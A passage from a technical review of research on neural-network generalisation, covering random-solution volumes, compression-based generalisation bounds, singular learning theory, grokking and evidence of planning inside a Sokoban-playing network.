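where $g$ is the correct class's output score minus the other's. It is about 0.27 when $g = 1$ but only about 0.000000002 when $g = 20$. Large starting weights produce large scores, so training almost stops as soon as every image is on the correct side of the boundary. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change a ReLU network's classifications.

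Peleg and Hein also started SGD from solutions found by guess and check. These solutions already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, so SGD evidently does more than fit the training data. In their experiments, it also increased the margin, the distance between the images and the boundary where the classification changes.

A defender of the volume hypothesis could object that SGD reaches a lower loss, and that random networks with an equally low loss might generalise just as well. Peleg and Hein partly answered this by stopping SGD after one epoch, when it and the random solutions had similar losses after correcting for the scale of the outputs. SGD still had better test accuracy. At the scale of these experiments, the networks that generalise best seem to occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

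### Width and depth

If volume explained why larger networks generalise better, guess and check should also improve with size. Peleg and Hein tested this on three architectures with up to 32 training images. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made almost no difference under guess and check. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and either worse or no better under SGD. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width came from SGD and the harm from depth came from the architecture.

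Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check worked better with wider networks, comparing networks at the same loss after dividing the outputs by a measure of weight size. Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by how strongly they respond to changes in the image, and the trend reversed. Without grouping networks by loss, average test accuracy barely changed with width. This comparison is more reliable because it does not depend on what the outputs are divided by.

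Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the question in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these matrices get wider, and can do worse than gradient descent, but that it generalises better as the number of matrices grows.

A small example suggests why width can hurt. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entry of

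$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 3 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

where the correct matrix has rank one, so that its second row is a multiple of its first. The missing entry is then 6. If the model is a column of two numbers times a row of two numbers, it can only produce matrices of rank one. Every random solution that fits the three known entries therefore gives 6. In a very wide model, each entry is the sum of many random products, and the four entries become almost independent. Fitting three of them then says almost nothing about the fourth.

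Depth can help because repeated multiplication exaggerates differences. Take two numbers, each the product of random factors that are equally likely to be 2 or one half. With one factor each, the larger number is at most four times the smaller. With 100 factors each, the ratio exceeds 200 more than half the time. A diagonal matrix with two entries that far apart is close to rank one.

This benefit depends on the correct answer being simple in the same way. Depth helped guess and check in matrix factorisation but harmed it in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, so neither result holds for deep networks in general.

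### Estimating volumes without drawing at random

Testing the hypothesis on larger data sets requires a way to measure volumes without drawing random networks until one fits the training data. Checking every network is not feasible either. In *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), Mele, Menichetti and colleagues calculate that checking every setting of 100 two-valued weights would take more than $10^{13}$ years at one setting per nanosecond. They instead use Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics, to estimate how many settings produce each level of training error.

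Pakman and colleagues extended this to training and test accuracy together. Their networks had 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of solutions is just the number of settings in it. The sampling works as follows:

1. Divide the possible combinations of training and test accuracy into cells, and start with the same estimated number of networks for each cell.
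2. Take one network and flip a few of its weights, usually between three and nine.
3. Measure the new network's training and test accuracy. If its cell has a lower estimate than the old one, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the old cell's estimate divided by the new cell's.
4. Raise the estimate for whichever cell the network is now in, which makes later visits to that cell less likely.
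5. Once the search has visited all the cells about equally often, make the adjustments smaller and continue until they are negligible.

If 70 per cent test accuracy is 1,000 times as common as 75 per cent, an ordinary random walk would spend about 1,000 times as long at 70. To visit both equally often, the algorithm must accept only about one in 1,000 proposed moves from 75 to 70. The ratio between the two volumes can therefore be calculated from the acceptance rate needed.

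Pakman and colleagues then looked only at networks that classified every training image correctly, and found the test accuracy that most of them shared. Nearly all random solutions would have an accuracy close to this peak. They compared it with gradient descent on the same binary networks, using either the whole training set at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in ten classes. Each cell gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of random sampling, GD and SGD, in that order:

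| Data and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
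| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap between random sampling and GD shrank from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Every gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but between 300 and 600 images the gap widened for the deeper MNIST network under both GD and SGD, and for the base and deeper Fashion-MNIST networks under SGD.

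On MNIST, the gap in percentage points shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100 per cent accuracy. The ratio of errors rose, with the base network's random solutions making 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the base network's ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

As the training sets grew, random solutions also clustered more tightly around a single test accuracy. Random solutions in wider networks did better than those in the base network in five of the six comparisons, whereas width did not usually help in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

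The experiments are still far from ordinary deep learning. The largest training sets contained only 1 per cent of MNIST's training images, and the longest run took 645 hours, or almost four weeks. The search covered only about ten percentage points of test accuracy around the estimated peak. Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model modern large-scale training and that ordinary networks, whose weights can take any value, need separate study.

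### Evidence that random solutions can be better

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. They define entropy as the logarithm of this volume. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had earlier run this kind of experiment on a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral, and found that badly overfitted solutions exist but have too little entropy to be a likely result of training.

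Yang and colleagues' tasks included a spiral, house prices and MNIST. According to the 2026 journal version of their paper, high-entropy solutions generally did better than solutions from SGD and other standard methods. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, and describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as having many training examples. The number of examples alone cannot be the explanation, since the MNIST experiment used only 250 images, and two of the three training sets in Pakman and colleagues' study were larger. The amount of data relative to the size of the network may matter more. The MNIST network had only 362 weights, which gives about 0.7 images per weight, compared with 0.008 for Pakman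 and colleagues' base network with 600 images. This explanation would fit the weaker advantage in wider networks, but it would also make the result less relevant to heavily overparameterised ones.

### More data and smaller regions

The training set also affects which solutions occupy the most volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on different amounts of data, then compared them in the loss landscape of a small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is one possible solution for a training set of those 60.

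They measured how far the weights could move from each solution in 500 random directions before the loss exceeded a threshold. In the loss landscape defined by the 60 images, networks trained on just those images occupied much larger regions than networks trained on the full data set. Yet the smaller, sharper solutions generalised better, with one architecture scoring 97.7 per cent on new images when trained on 60,000 images and 67.5 per cent when trained on 60.

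This is a counterexample to the claim that the flattest solution to a given training set generalises best. It is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which predicts that training on 60 images will miss the better solutions because they occupy such small regions. An optimiser could not use those 60 images to distinguish the good sharp solutions from the many others. Fan and colleagues also found that adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions even more than adding correctly labelled ones, so most sharp solutions are probably bad.

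Adding correct examples makes the large regions shrink faster than the small ones, until a formerly small region becomes the largest. On MNIST, the greatest distance the weights could move fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. A thousand times as much data cuts this distance to about 28 per cent of its original value, and the volume over $N$ directions to about $0.28^N$ of its original value.

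The pattern did not always hold in a two-dimensional spiral task or in arithmetic with remainders. In these tasks, networks trained on a large enough data set sometimes ended up in smaller regions than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that the small regions may be so numerous that they take up more volume in total than the larger ones. Their method measures one region at a time, so it cannot test this possibility.

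In the arithmetic task, the volume also shrank steadily as training continued from 500 to 5,000 epochs. Training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But when Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and used smaller batches or sharpness-aware minimisation, both volume and accuracy increased. Flatness may therefore help to compare solutions from different training methods on the same data, while more data improves generalisation in a different way.

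### The chance of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured a similar kind of volume in larger networks. They start from a trained network, choose a random direction, and search for the distance at which the outputs diverge from the original's by a set threshold, usually an average of 0.01 nats. If $r$ is this distance and the network has $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions.

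Raising the distance to such a high power makes the average hard to estimate. A few rare directions in which the region extends slightly further can account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them and greatly underestimate the volume. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using curvature information that the Adam optimiser already records, and correct the average for the uneven sampling.

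Some regions also have infinite volume, for instance because certain pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them have no effect. To get a finite answer, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by its probability under the distribution of initial weights, which gives the chance that a random initialisation would fall within the region.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated this chance at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M, a small language model. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 for each of its roughly 31 million weights. Common formats store each weight in at most 32 bits, so the estimate gives no evidence that the model is compressible. The method tends to underestimate volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

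Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose "poisoned" an image classifier with 3.4 million weights by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images, and it ended in a smaller region than a normally trained network. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger region, because the conflicting objective slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

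Like the 2020 experiments, this does not show how good a typical solution is. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD samples exactly in proportion to volume. They think it more plausible that volume determines which low-loss region training reaches, but not where in that region it stops. A direct test would measure the volume of starting weights from which SGD reaches a given behaviour, since this is almost exactly the chance that SGD produces that behaviour. Researchers who use the local learning coefficient study a related quantity, how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerated loss gets smaller.

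### How much comes from the architecture

Pakman and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much the architecture and GD each contribute. With ten equally common classes, a function chosen at random from all those that fit the training images would be right on about 10 per cent of new ones. Any accuracy random networks achieve above this must come from the architecture. Random networks achieved between 38 and 51 per cent of GD's improvement over chance with 30 training images, and between 83 and 91 per cent with 600.

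The architecture therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over chance once there are a few hundred examples, at least in these binary networks. But with 600 images, gradient descent still made about half as many errors as random sampling on MNIST, and 16 to 36 per cent fewer on Fashion-MNIST. The contributions of architecture and gradient descent can be separated only approximately, because gradient descent works through the same architecture and its results depend on the starting weights and step size. Nobody has measured these contributions for large networks with ordinary weights and full data sets.

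The larger margins that Peleg and Hein observed are a more likely source of gradient descent's advantage in these experiments than the noise of small batches, which Keskar and colleagues thought was responsible for flat minima. Gradient descent can keep increasing the margins after every training example is correct, whereas guess and check stops at the first fit. The noise does not seem to be responsible, since GD, which has none, had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

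## 2022 to 2026: In what sense trained networks are compressible

A solution that fills a large share of weight space has a short code, because random draws find it quickly. Researchers also call a network compressible if it still works after they delete or round its weights. A network can have one of these properties without the other.

### Four kinds of compression

"Compressible" can refer to at least four properties:

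| Property | What it allows | Account that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer weights | Setting most weights to zero | Lottery tickets |
| Fewer bits per weight | Rounding the weights coarsely | Flat minima |
| Fewer effective degrees of freedom | Moving the weights in many directions, often several weights at once, with little effect on the loss | Flat minima, if flatness means volume |
| A shorter program | Computing the same function with a short piece of code | Neither, without a further assumption |

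A network whose weights are all +1 or −1, like those in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, can be stored with one bit per weight but may need every weight, whereas a pruned network with ten weights may need each of them to eight decimal places. In the model $abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$, any values with $ab = 1$ fit an example with input 1 and answer 1. Neither weight can be zero, but only their product matters, so the model has one effective degree of freedom.

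A short program can sometimes describe a network that other kinds of compression, such as pruning and rounding, cannot shrink. If a weight has to equal π to a thousand digits, rounding loses the required precision, but a few lines of code can compute the digits. Similarly, if a feedforward network contains repeated copies of a search step, pruning and rounding leave the copies in place, while a program could store the step once.

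A trained network's activations can also be compressible. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, used a fixed random projection to shrink the features that enter a trained network's final layer. Cutting ResNet-50's 2,048 features to 128 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 82.4 to 80.2 per cent, and cutting BERT's 768 features to 64 lowered its accuracy on a language task from 83.7 to 83.6 per cent. All the weights that compute those features stayed in place, so the networks were hardly any smaller.

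### From a short description to a guarantee

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used compression to derive generalisation guarantees for deep networks. According to the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), their algorithm projects the weight matrices to reduce the number of effective parameters. It relies on noise added inside a trained network having little effect on the output.

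The simplest guarantee of this type comes from counting. Fix a code before looking at the training data. At most $2^b$ networks have a description of exactly $b$ bits. For any one of them, the chance that its training error on $n$ examples is lower than its true error by more than $g$ is at most $e^{-2ng^2}$. Adding up these chances gives at most $2^b e^{-2ng^2}$. Setting this total equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $g$ gives

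$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all the $b$-bit networks at once. With 50,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 8.3 percentage points for a network of 1,000 bits and 26 points for one of 10,000 bits. At 166,000 bits, which is enough to store every CIFAR-10 label, it exceeds 100 points and the guarantee is empty.

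The code has to be chosen before training, since otherwise anyone could give the trained network the one-bit name "1". Apart from that, any kind of compression will do, as long as the description includes everything needed to rebuild the network.

### Bounds for image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first such guarantees for networks of practical size, but described them as far from tight. It estimated that a sharp bound would require compressing a network with 90 per cent training accuracy to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size it had achieved. By the formula above, a network compressed that far would have an error of at most 36 per cent.

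Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by building compression into training:

1. Choose a random slice of weight space through the starting weights, much as Larsen and colleagues did, and train only the $d$ coordinates within it.
2. Round the coordinates to a few shared values, and continue training so that both can adapt.
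3. Write down the rounded coordinates, using shorter codes for more common values.
4. Try different settings, such as the number of coordinates, keep the one with the best bound, and add a few bits to record the choice.

For example, 1,000 coordinates with four equally common values take 2,000 bits, plus 106 bits for the list of values and their frequencies. This is enough even if the network has millions of weights, because the receiver can regenerate the starting weights and the slice from a shared random seed. The scheme uses few degrees of freedom and few bits per coordinate, but it does not delete any weights.

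These are the resulting upper limits on test error, with 95 per cent confidence:

| Data | Best earlier method | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, with pre-training on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

The network with the best MNIST bound took up 0.38 KB, or about 3,000 bits, whereas the training labels contain about 199,000 bits. It therefore cannot have stored more than a small fraction of the label information. If a network is pre-trained, the bound covers only what it learned afterwards, because the pre-trained weights are taken as given.

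Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether compressibility depends on the data. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound was 100 per cent. A small number of coordinates could not fit the labels, and a larger number took more bits to describe than the labels did. Shuffling the pixels made convolutional networks, which exploit the arrangement of an image, much less compressible. It did not affect a fully connected network of the same size, which does not use this arrangement. A trained network is therefore compressible only if its architecture suits a pattern in the data.

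Small-batch noise made little difference to the bound. On MNIST the bound was 11.55 per cent with SGD and 11.20 per cent with full-batch training, and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the figures were 74.7 and 75.3 per cent. This agrees with the binary-network experiments, in which gradient descent without noise did at least as well.

Using part of the training set to choose the code can give much lower bounds, and it reduced the bound for CIFAR-10 to 16.6 per cent. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds explain little, because nearly all the learning can take place while the code is being chosen. The remaining data then serve as a held-out test, which shows that the network works but doesn't explain why.

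### The compressed copy and the original

These guarantees apply only to the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, make this point about Arora and colleagues' result and offer a framework that extends the result to the original network. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether their own bounds can be extended in this way. Their case differs slightly because they trained inside a slice from the start, so their compressed network is not a copy of an ordinary one.

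A guarantee for a compressed copy of a network also applies to the original, with a small correction, if the two rarely disagree on new inputs. The original's error is at most the copy's error plus the share of new inputs on which their answers differ. Networks that agree on the training set may still disagree on new inputs, so this share must be measured or bounded separately.

Zhang and Louis (2025) object in *Position*, a paper on how easily measures of generalisation break down, that Lotfi and colleagues' bounds mostly reflect the compressed network's training error. As they enlarged the training set, this error rose towards the compressed network's test error, while its description length barely changed. An uncompressed network often has almost no training error, so the bounds may describe the compression method better than they describe the original network.

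The size of the ImageNet network supports this objection. For a network compressed to 46.3 KB, the simple formula adds about 32 percentage points to the training error, and the tighter formula that Lotfi and colleagues used adds less. Their bounds on the ImageNet error were above 90 per cent, so the compressed network must have misclassified more than half of its training images. The constant description length is weaker evidence, because the length can hardly change if the numbers of coordinates and shared values are fixed. Lotfi and colleagues normally adjust the number of coordinates to suit the data instead.

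Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set, the same quantity that matters for the volume hypothesis. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in error as training data increased. A popular PAC-Bayes measure computed from the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three. Their result is good evidence that the architecture's own bias matters, but it cannot show what training adds because they calculate the probability with a Gaussian process, which cannot represent feature learning or the effect of the optimiser.

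### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, and the models had over 800 million parameters. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), these first bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text.

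The 2024 paper extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents as training examples. For a model that takes a billion bits to store and is trained on 10 million documents, the square-root term is about 5.9, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because error rates can't exceed 1. With a trillion independent examples, the term would be about 0.019. Tokens are not independent, because each depends on the text before it, so the proof is more complicated than this calculation.

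Lotfi and colleagues found in 2022 that their bounds favoured smaller networks, as might be expected if larger models need longer descriptions. Larger networks usually generalise better, however, and the team suspected that a better compression method might reverse the pattern. The 2023 paper reports this reversal for language models. *Requential Coding* (2026), which compresses models using training data that they generate themselves, also finds that the bounds improve with size when each model is trained once on the same two billion tokens. Bounds based on rounding the weights after training were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

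These results partly support Hubinger's claim that larger networks find simpler solutions. But a bound adds training loss to description length, so it can improve even if the description gets longer. Models that see each token once are also unlikely to have fitted their training data exactly, so they are not in the regime where Hubinger made his argument.

Someone who only wants a guarantee can usually get one from held-out data. Testing any network on 10,000 new examples gives its error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, however long the network's description is. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares held-out guarantees with PAC-Bayes bounds for adaptors, which are small sets of weights added to a language model. Adaptors that performed equally well received similar held-out guarantees even when their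 description lengths differed by a factor of a thousand, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds gave better guarantees to the more compressed ones.

### Volume and singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by how fast the volume of good solutions shrinks as the tolerated loss gets smaller. Take two weights, $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1, and compare three losses whose minimum is zero:

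| Loss | Area with loss up to 0.0001 | Area with loss up to 0.000001 | Area shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2+y^2$ | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 100 |
| $x^2$ | 0.04 | 0.004 | 10 |
| $(xy)^2$ | 0.22 | 0.032 | 7 |

The good solutions form a small disc for the first loss, a strip for the second, and a cross along both axes for the third.

In general, for a small tolerance $\epsilon$, the volume is approximately

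$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the volume includes only weights near one particular solution, $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. In the examples, $\lambda$ is 1 for the disc and one half for the strip and the cross. The cross has $m = 2$, so its area shrinks by a factor of 7 rather than 10.

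If the loss curves in all $d$ directions around a solution, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ gives an effective number of parameters. This can differ from the number of curved directions. At the centre of the cross, the Hessian is zero, as if neither weight needed any precision, but moving both weights together raises the loss. There, $\lambda$ is the same as for a strip with one curved direction.

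Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this exponent to description length. They prove that, under certain conditions, $n$ examples can be sent with a code about $\lambda\ln n$ nats longer than the ideal one. The code assigns shorter descriptions to functions that fill more of weight space, so "simple" means simple for a given architecture, as in the earlier forum argument about broad regions.

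For a solution with average loss $L$, the main terms of the total length are

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 10$, and another has a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 50$. With 1,000 examples, their totals are 169 and 435, so the simpler solution has the lower total. With 100,000 examples, the totals are about 10,115 and 9,576, so the more complex solution has the lower one. The totals are equal at about 43,000 examples. This trade-off fits Fan and colleagues' finding that more data can make a relatively small region the largest one left.

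### Testing the learning coefficient

Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training. They rounded each copy's weights to a set of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. A model that needs fewer values is more compressible.

They estimated the local learning coefficient by adding noise to the weights, letting the loss and a second force pull them back towards the trained values, and measuring the average rise in loss. If the loss is a simple bowl, their settings make a direction of curvature $c$ contribute

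$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{c+10}$$

A direction with a curvature of 200 adds 0.48 to the estimate, and one with a curvature of 0.02 adds 0.001. The estimate is therefore a soft count of steep directions, much like Larsen and colleagues' formula for random slices.

Within each model, copies with a higher estimate needed more values. Over a wide range of training, a straight line fitted this relation with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But both quantities rose steadily during training, which tends to make any two quantities strongly correlated. Plotting the required number of values against the training step gave similar curves. A comparison of different networks at the same loss or stage of training would be more convincing.

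Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the estimate rose, but for the largest model it levelled off late in training. The results from deleting attention heads were so irregular that the team did not compare them with the estimates.

The estimates also look far too small, in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. With $\lambda = 500$, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the main term of their formula gives half a millionth of a bit per weight. The soft count suggests one reason, since it nearly ignores directions of low curvature, of which there may be millions. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and depend on the settings, and they compare only copies of the same model with the same settings.

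The theory also faces objections. Its results describe very small tolerances, but a rise in loss of 0.5 is not small, since it typically cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 40 per cent. The theory also assumes that examples are independent, which is a poor description of text. Most importantly, its account of how learners trade fit against complexity is about Bayesian learning, and nobody has proved that SGD makes the same trade. However, other researchers did observe the loss falling as the coefficient rose in a small network, under both Bayesian learning and SGD.

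The Pythia models became less compressible as they trained and their loss fell, so SGD does not steadily simplify a network. It may still favour compressible solutions in the sense of preferring the simplest of those that fit equally well.

### Grokking as a test case

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples first and generalises much later, so researchers can compare two solutions that both fit the training data. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this in a task where the answer is the product of a few inputs, each 1 or −1. Early in training, the output came from a dense subnetwork that generalised poorly. Later, the weights of a few hidden units grew quickly while those of the other units slowly shrank, and these few units came to determine the output as test accuracy rose.

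Here the better solution uses fewer units, as the lottery-ticket account would suggest. But a sparse subnetwork that dominates late in training may not have been a winning ticket at the start. The correct answer also depends on only a few inputs, so the task favours a sparse solution.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay before a network generalises by comparing the efficiency of its circuits, the parts that carry out particular computations. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores with small weights. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn than the memorising one but is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, because the network must store each one separately.

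Suppose that memorising $n$ examples needs weights whose squares add up to $0.1n$, while the general rule needs a total of 50 however many examples there are. Memorising then needs the smaller total only when there are fewer than 500 examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed a prediction of this kind, that a network that has already generalised can go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough data set. They called this ungrokking.

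This is strong evidence that training can select whichever of two solutions has smaller weights, at least in small networks on artificial tasks. Smaller weights have a shorter description under Hinton and van Camp's Gaussian code, but this does not necessarily mean fewer weights or a shorter program. The explanation depends on weight decay, so it does not show that SGD would select the same solution without a penalty. In Fan and colleagues' arithmetic task, the volume around the solution shrank during grokking, so a solution can evidently become more compressible by one measure and less compressible by another.

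### Compressing the width

*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, contains a theorem about compressing networks before training. It starts from the fact that swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, does not change a network's output. If a layer has very many units, some must have nearly the same weights, so a few of them can replace the rest.

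If three units have incoming weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each with an importance of 1, the method can delete the middle unit and raise the importance of the other two to 1.5. The total importance is still 3 and the weighted sum is still 0.6, but the weighted sum of squares changes from 0.14 to 0.15. Matching higher powers as well requires more units but reduces the error. The method repeats this for each cluster of similar units in turn. It then incorporates each remaining unit's importance into its outgoing weight and adjusts its training steps to match.

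If each unit has $m$ weights, Wang and colleagues proved that a layer of width $d$ can shrink to a width of order

$$\left(\ln\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)^m$$

while the predictions after training change by at most $\varepsilon$. In one test they compressed a network from 10,000 units to 1,000 before it learned a function of two variables. The two networks' predictions were nearly identical throughout training, under several update rules and step sizes.

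The theorem assumes that the trained output depends smoothly on the starting weights, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how generally this holds. It is also unknown how far the layers of a deep network can shrink. The number of weights per unit is a more practical obstacle. A unit that reads an MNIST image has 784 incoming weights and at least one outgoing weight. With $m = 785$ weights per unit, matching sums and squares alone can require up to 309,291 units, far more than an ordinary layer has. Wang and colleagues hope that real networks have a simpler structure that avoids this problem.

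They present the result as a proof of a "dynamical" lottery ticket hypothesis, but their method changes the outgoing weights and the training steps, whereas Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets keep their original weights and train normally. The compressed starting weights also differ from winning tickets in not depending on the training data. Where the assumptions hold, the theorem applies to random labels as well as true ones, so it cannot explain generalisation.

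### Sparse updates in language models

The change that one stage of training makes to a network can also be compressible. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Across ten models and seven algorithms, only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed. When they trained just those weights, they recovered the same test accuracy and nearly the same final weights.

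This subnetwork resembles a winning ticket, but it sits inside a working model and depends on the frozen weights. The experimenters also identified it from a completed training run, as is done in pruning. Some of the sparsity may come from rounding. A common 16-bit format cannot record a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight, so weights that seem unchanged may have moved slightly.

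Although few weights changed, the changes were spread over almost every weight matrix and had nearly full rank, so they did not lie along a few directions. Fine-tuning on labelled examples can do the opposite, changing many weights along only a few directions. Urdshals and colleagues cite a case in which adjusting 200 numbers gave a 335-million-parameter model 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. Those numbers controlled movement within a random slice of the space of possible weights, which can change all the weights at once.

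A sparse update can still have a long description. If 10 per cent of a billion weights change, recording which ones takes about 470 million bits, and their new values take 1.6 billion more at 16 bits each. That is far too many bits for a useful guarantee from a few thousand training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore looks for updates with as few parameters as possible. Its bounds take the pre-trained model as given, so they cover only what reinforcement learning added.

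## 2023 to 2026: Whether training favours agent-like solutions

A compressible network need not plan or pursue goals. The image classifiers that Lotfi and colleagues compressed to a few thousand bits only map pictures to labels. Hubinger's 2019 step from compressibility to mesa-optimisers requires showing that some trained networks plan or search, and that training produced this solution because it was simple or flat, not just because it scored well. Researchers have since found planning inside a few networks, but it is much harder to establish why training produced it.

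### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player must push every box in a small walled grid onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called a DRC to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good results but gives the network no model of what its moves will do. The version later studies examined has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It solved more levels when forced to wait at the start, which suggested it was using the time to plan.

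In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in a network's activations. They count a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's route. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to do much planning itself, and did far better than a similar probe given only the board.

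A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' own vectors to the activations to steer the network onto the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level that way, compared with adding vectors from untrained probes:

| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
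|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

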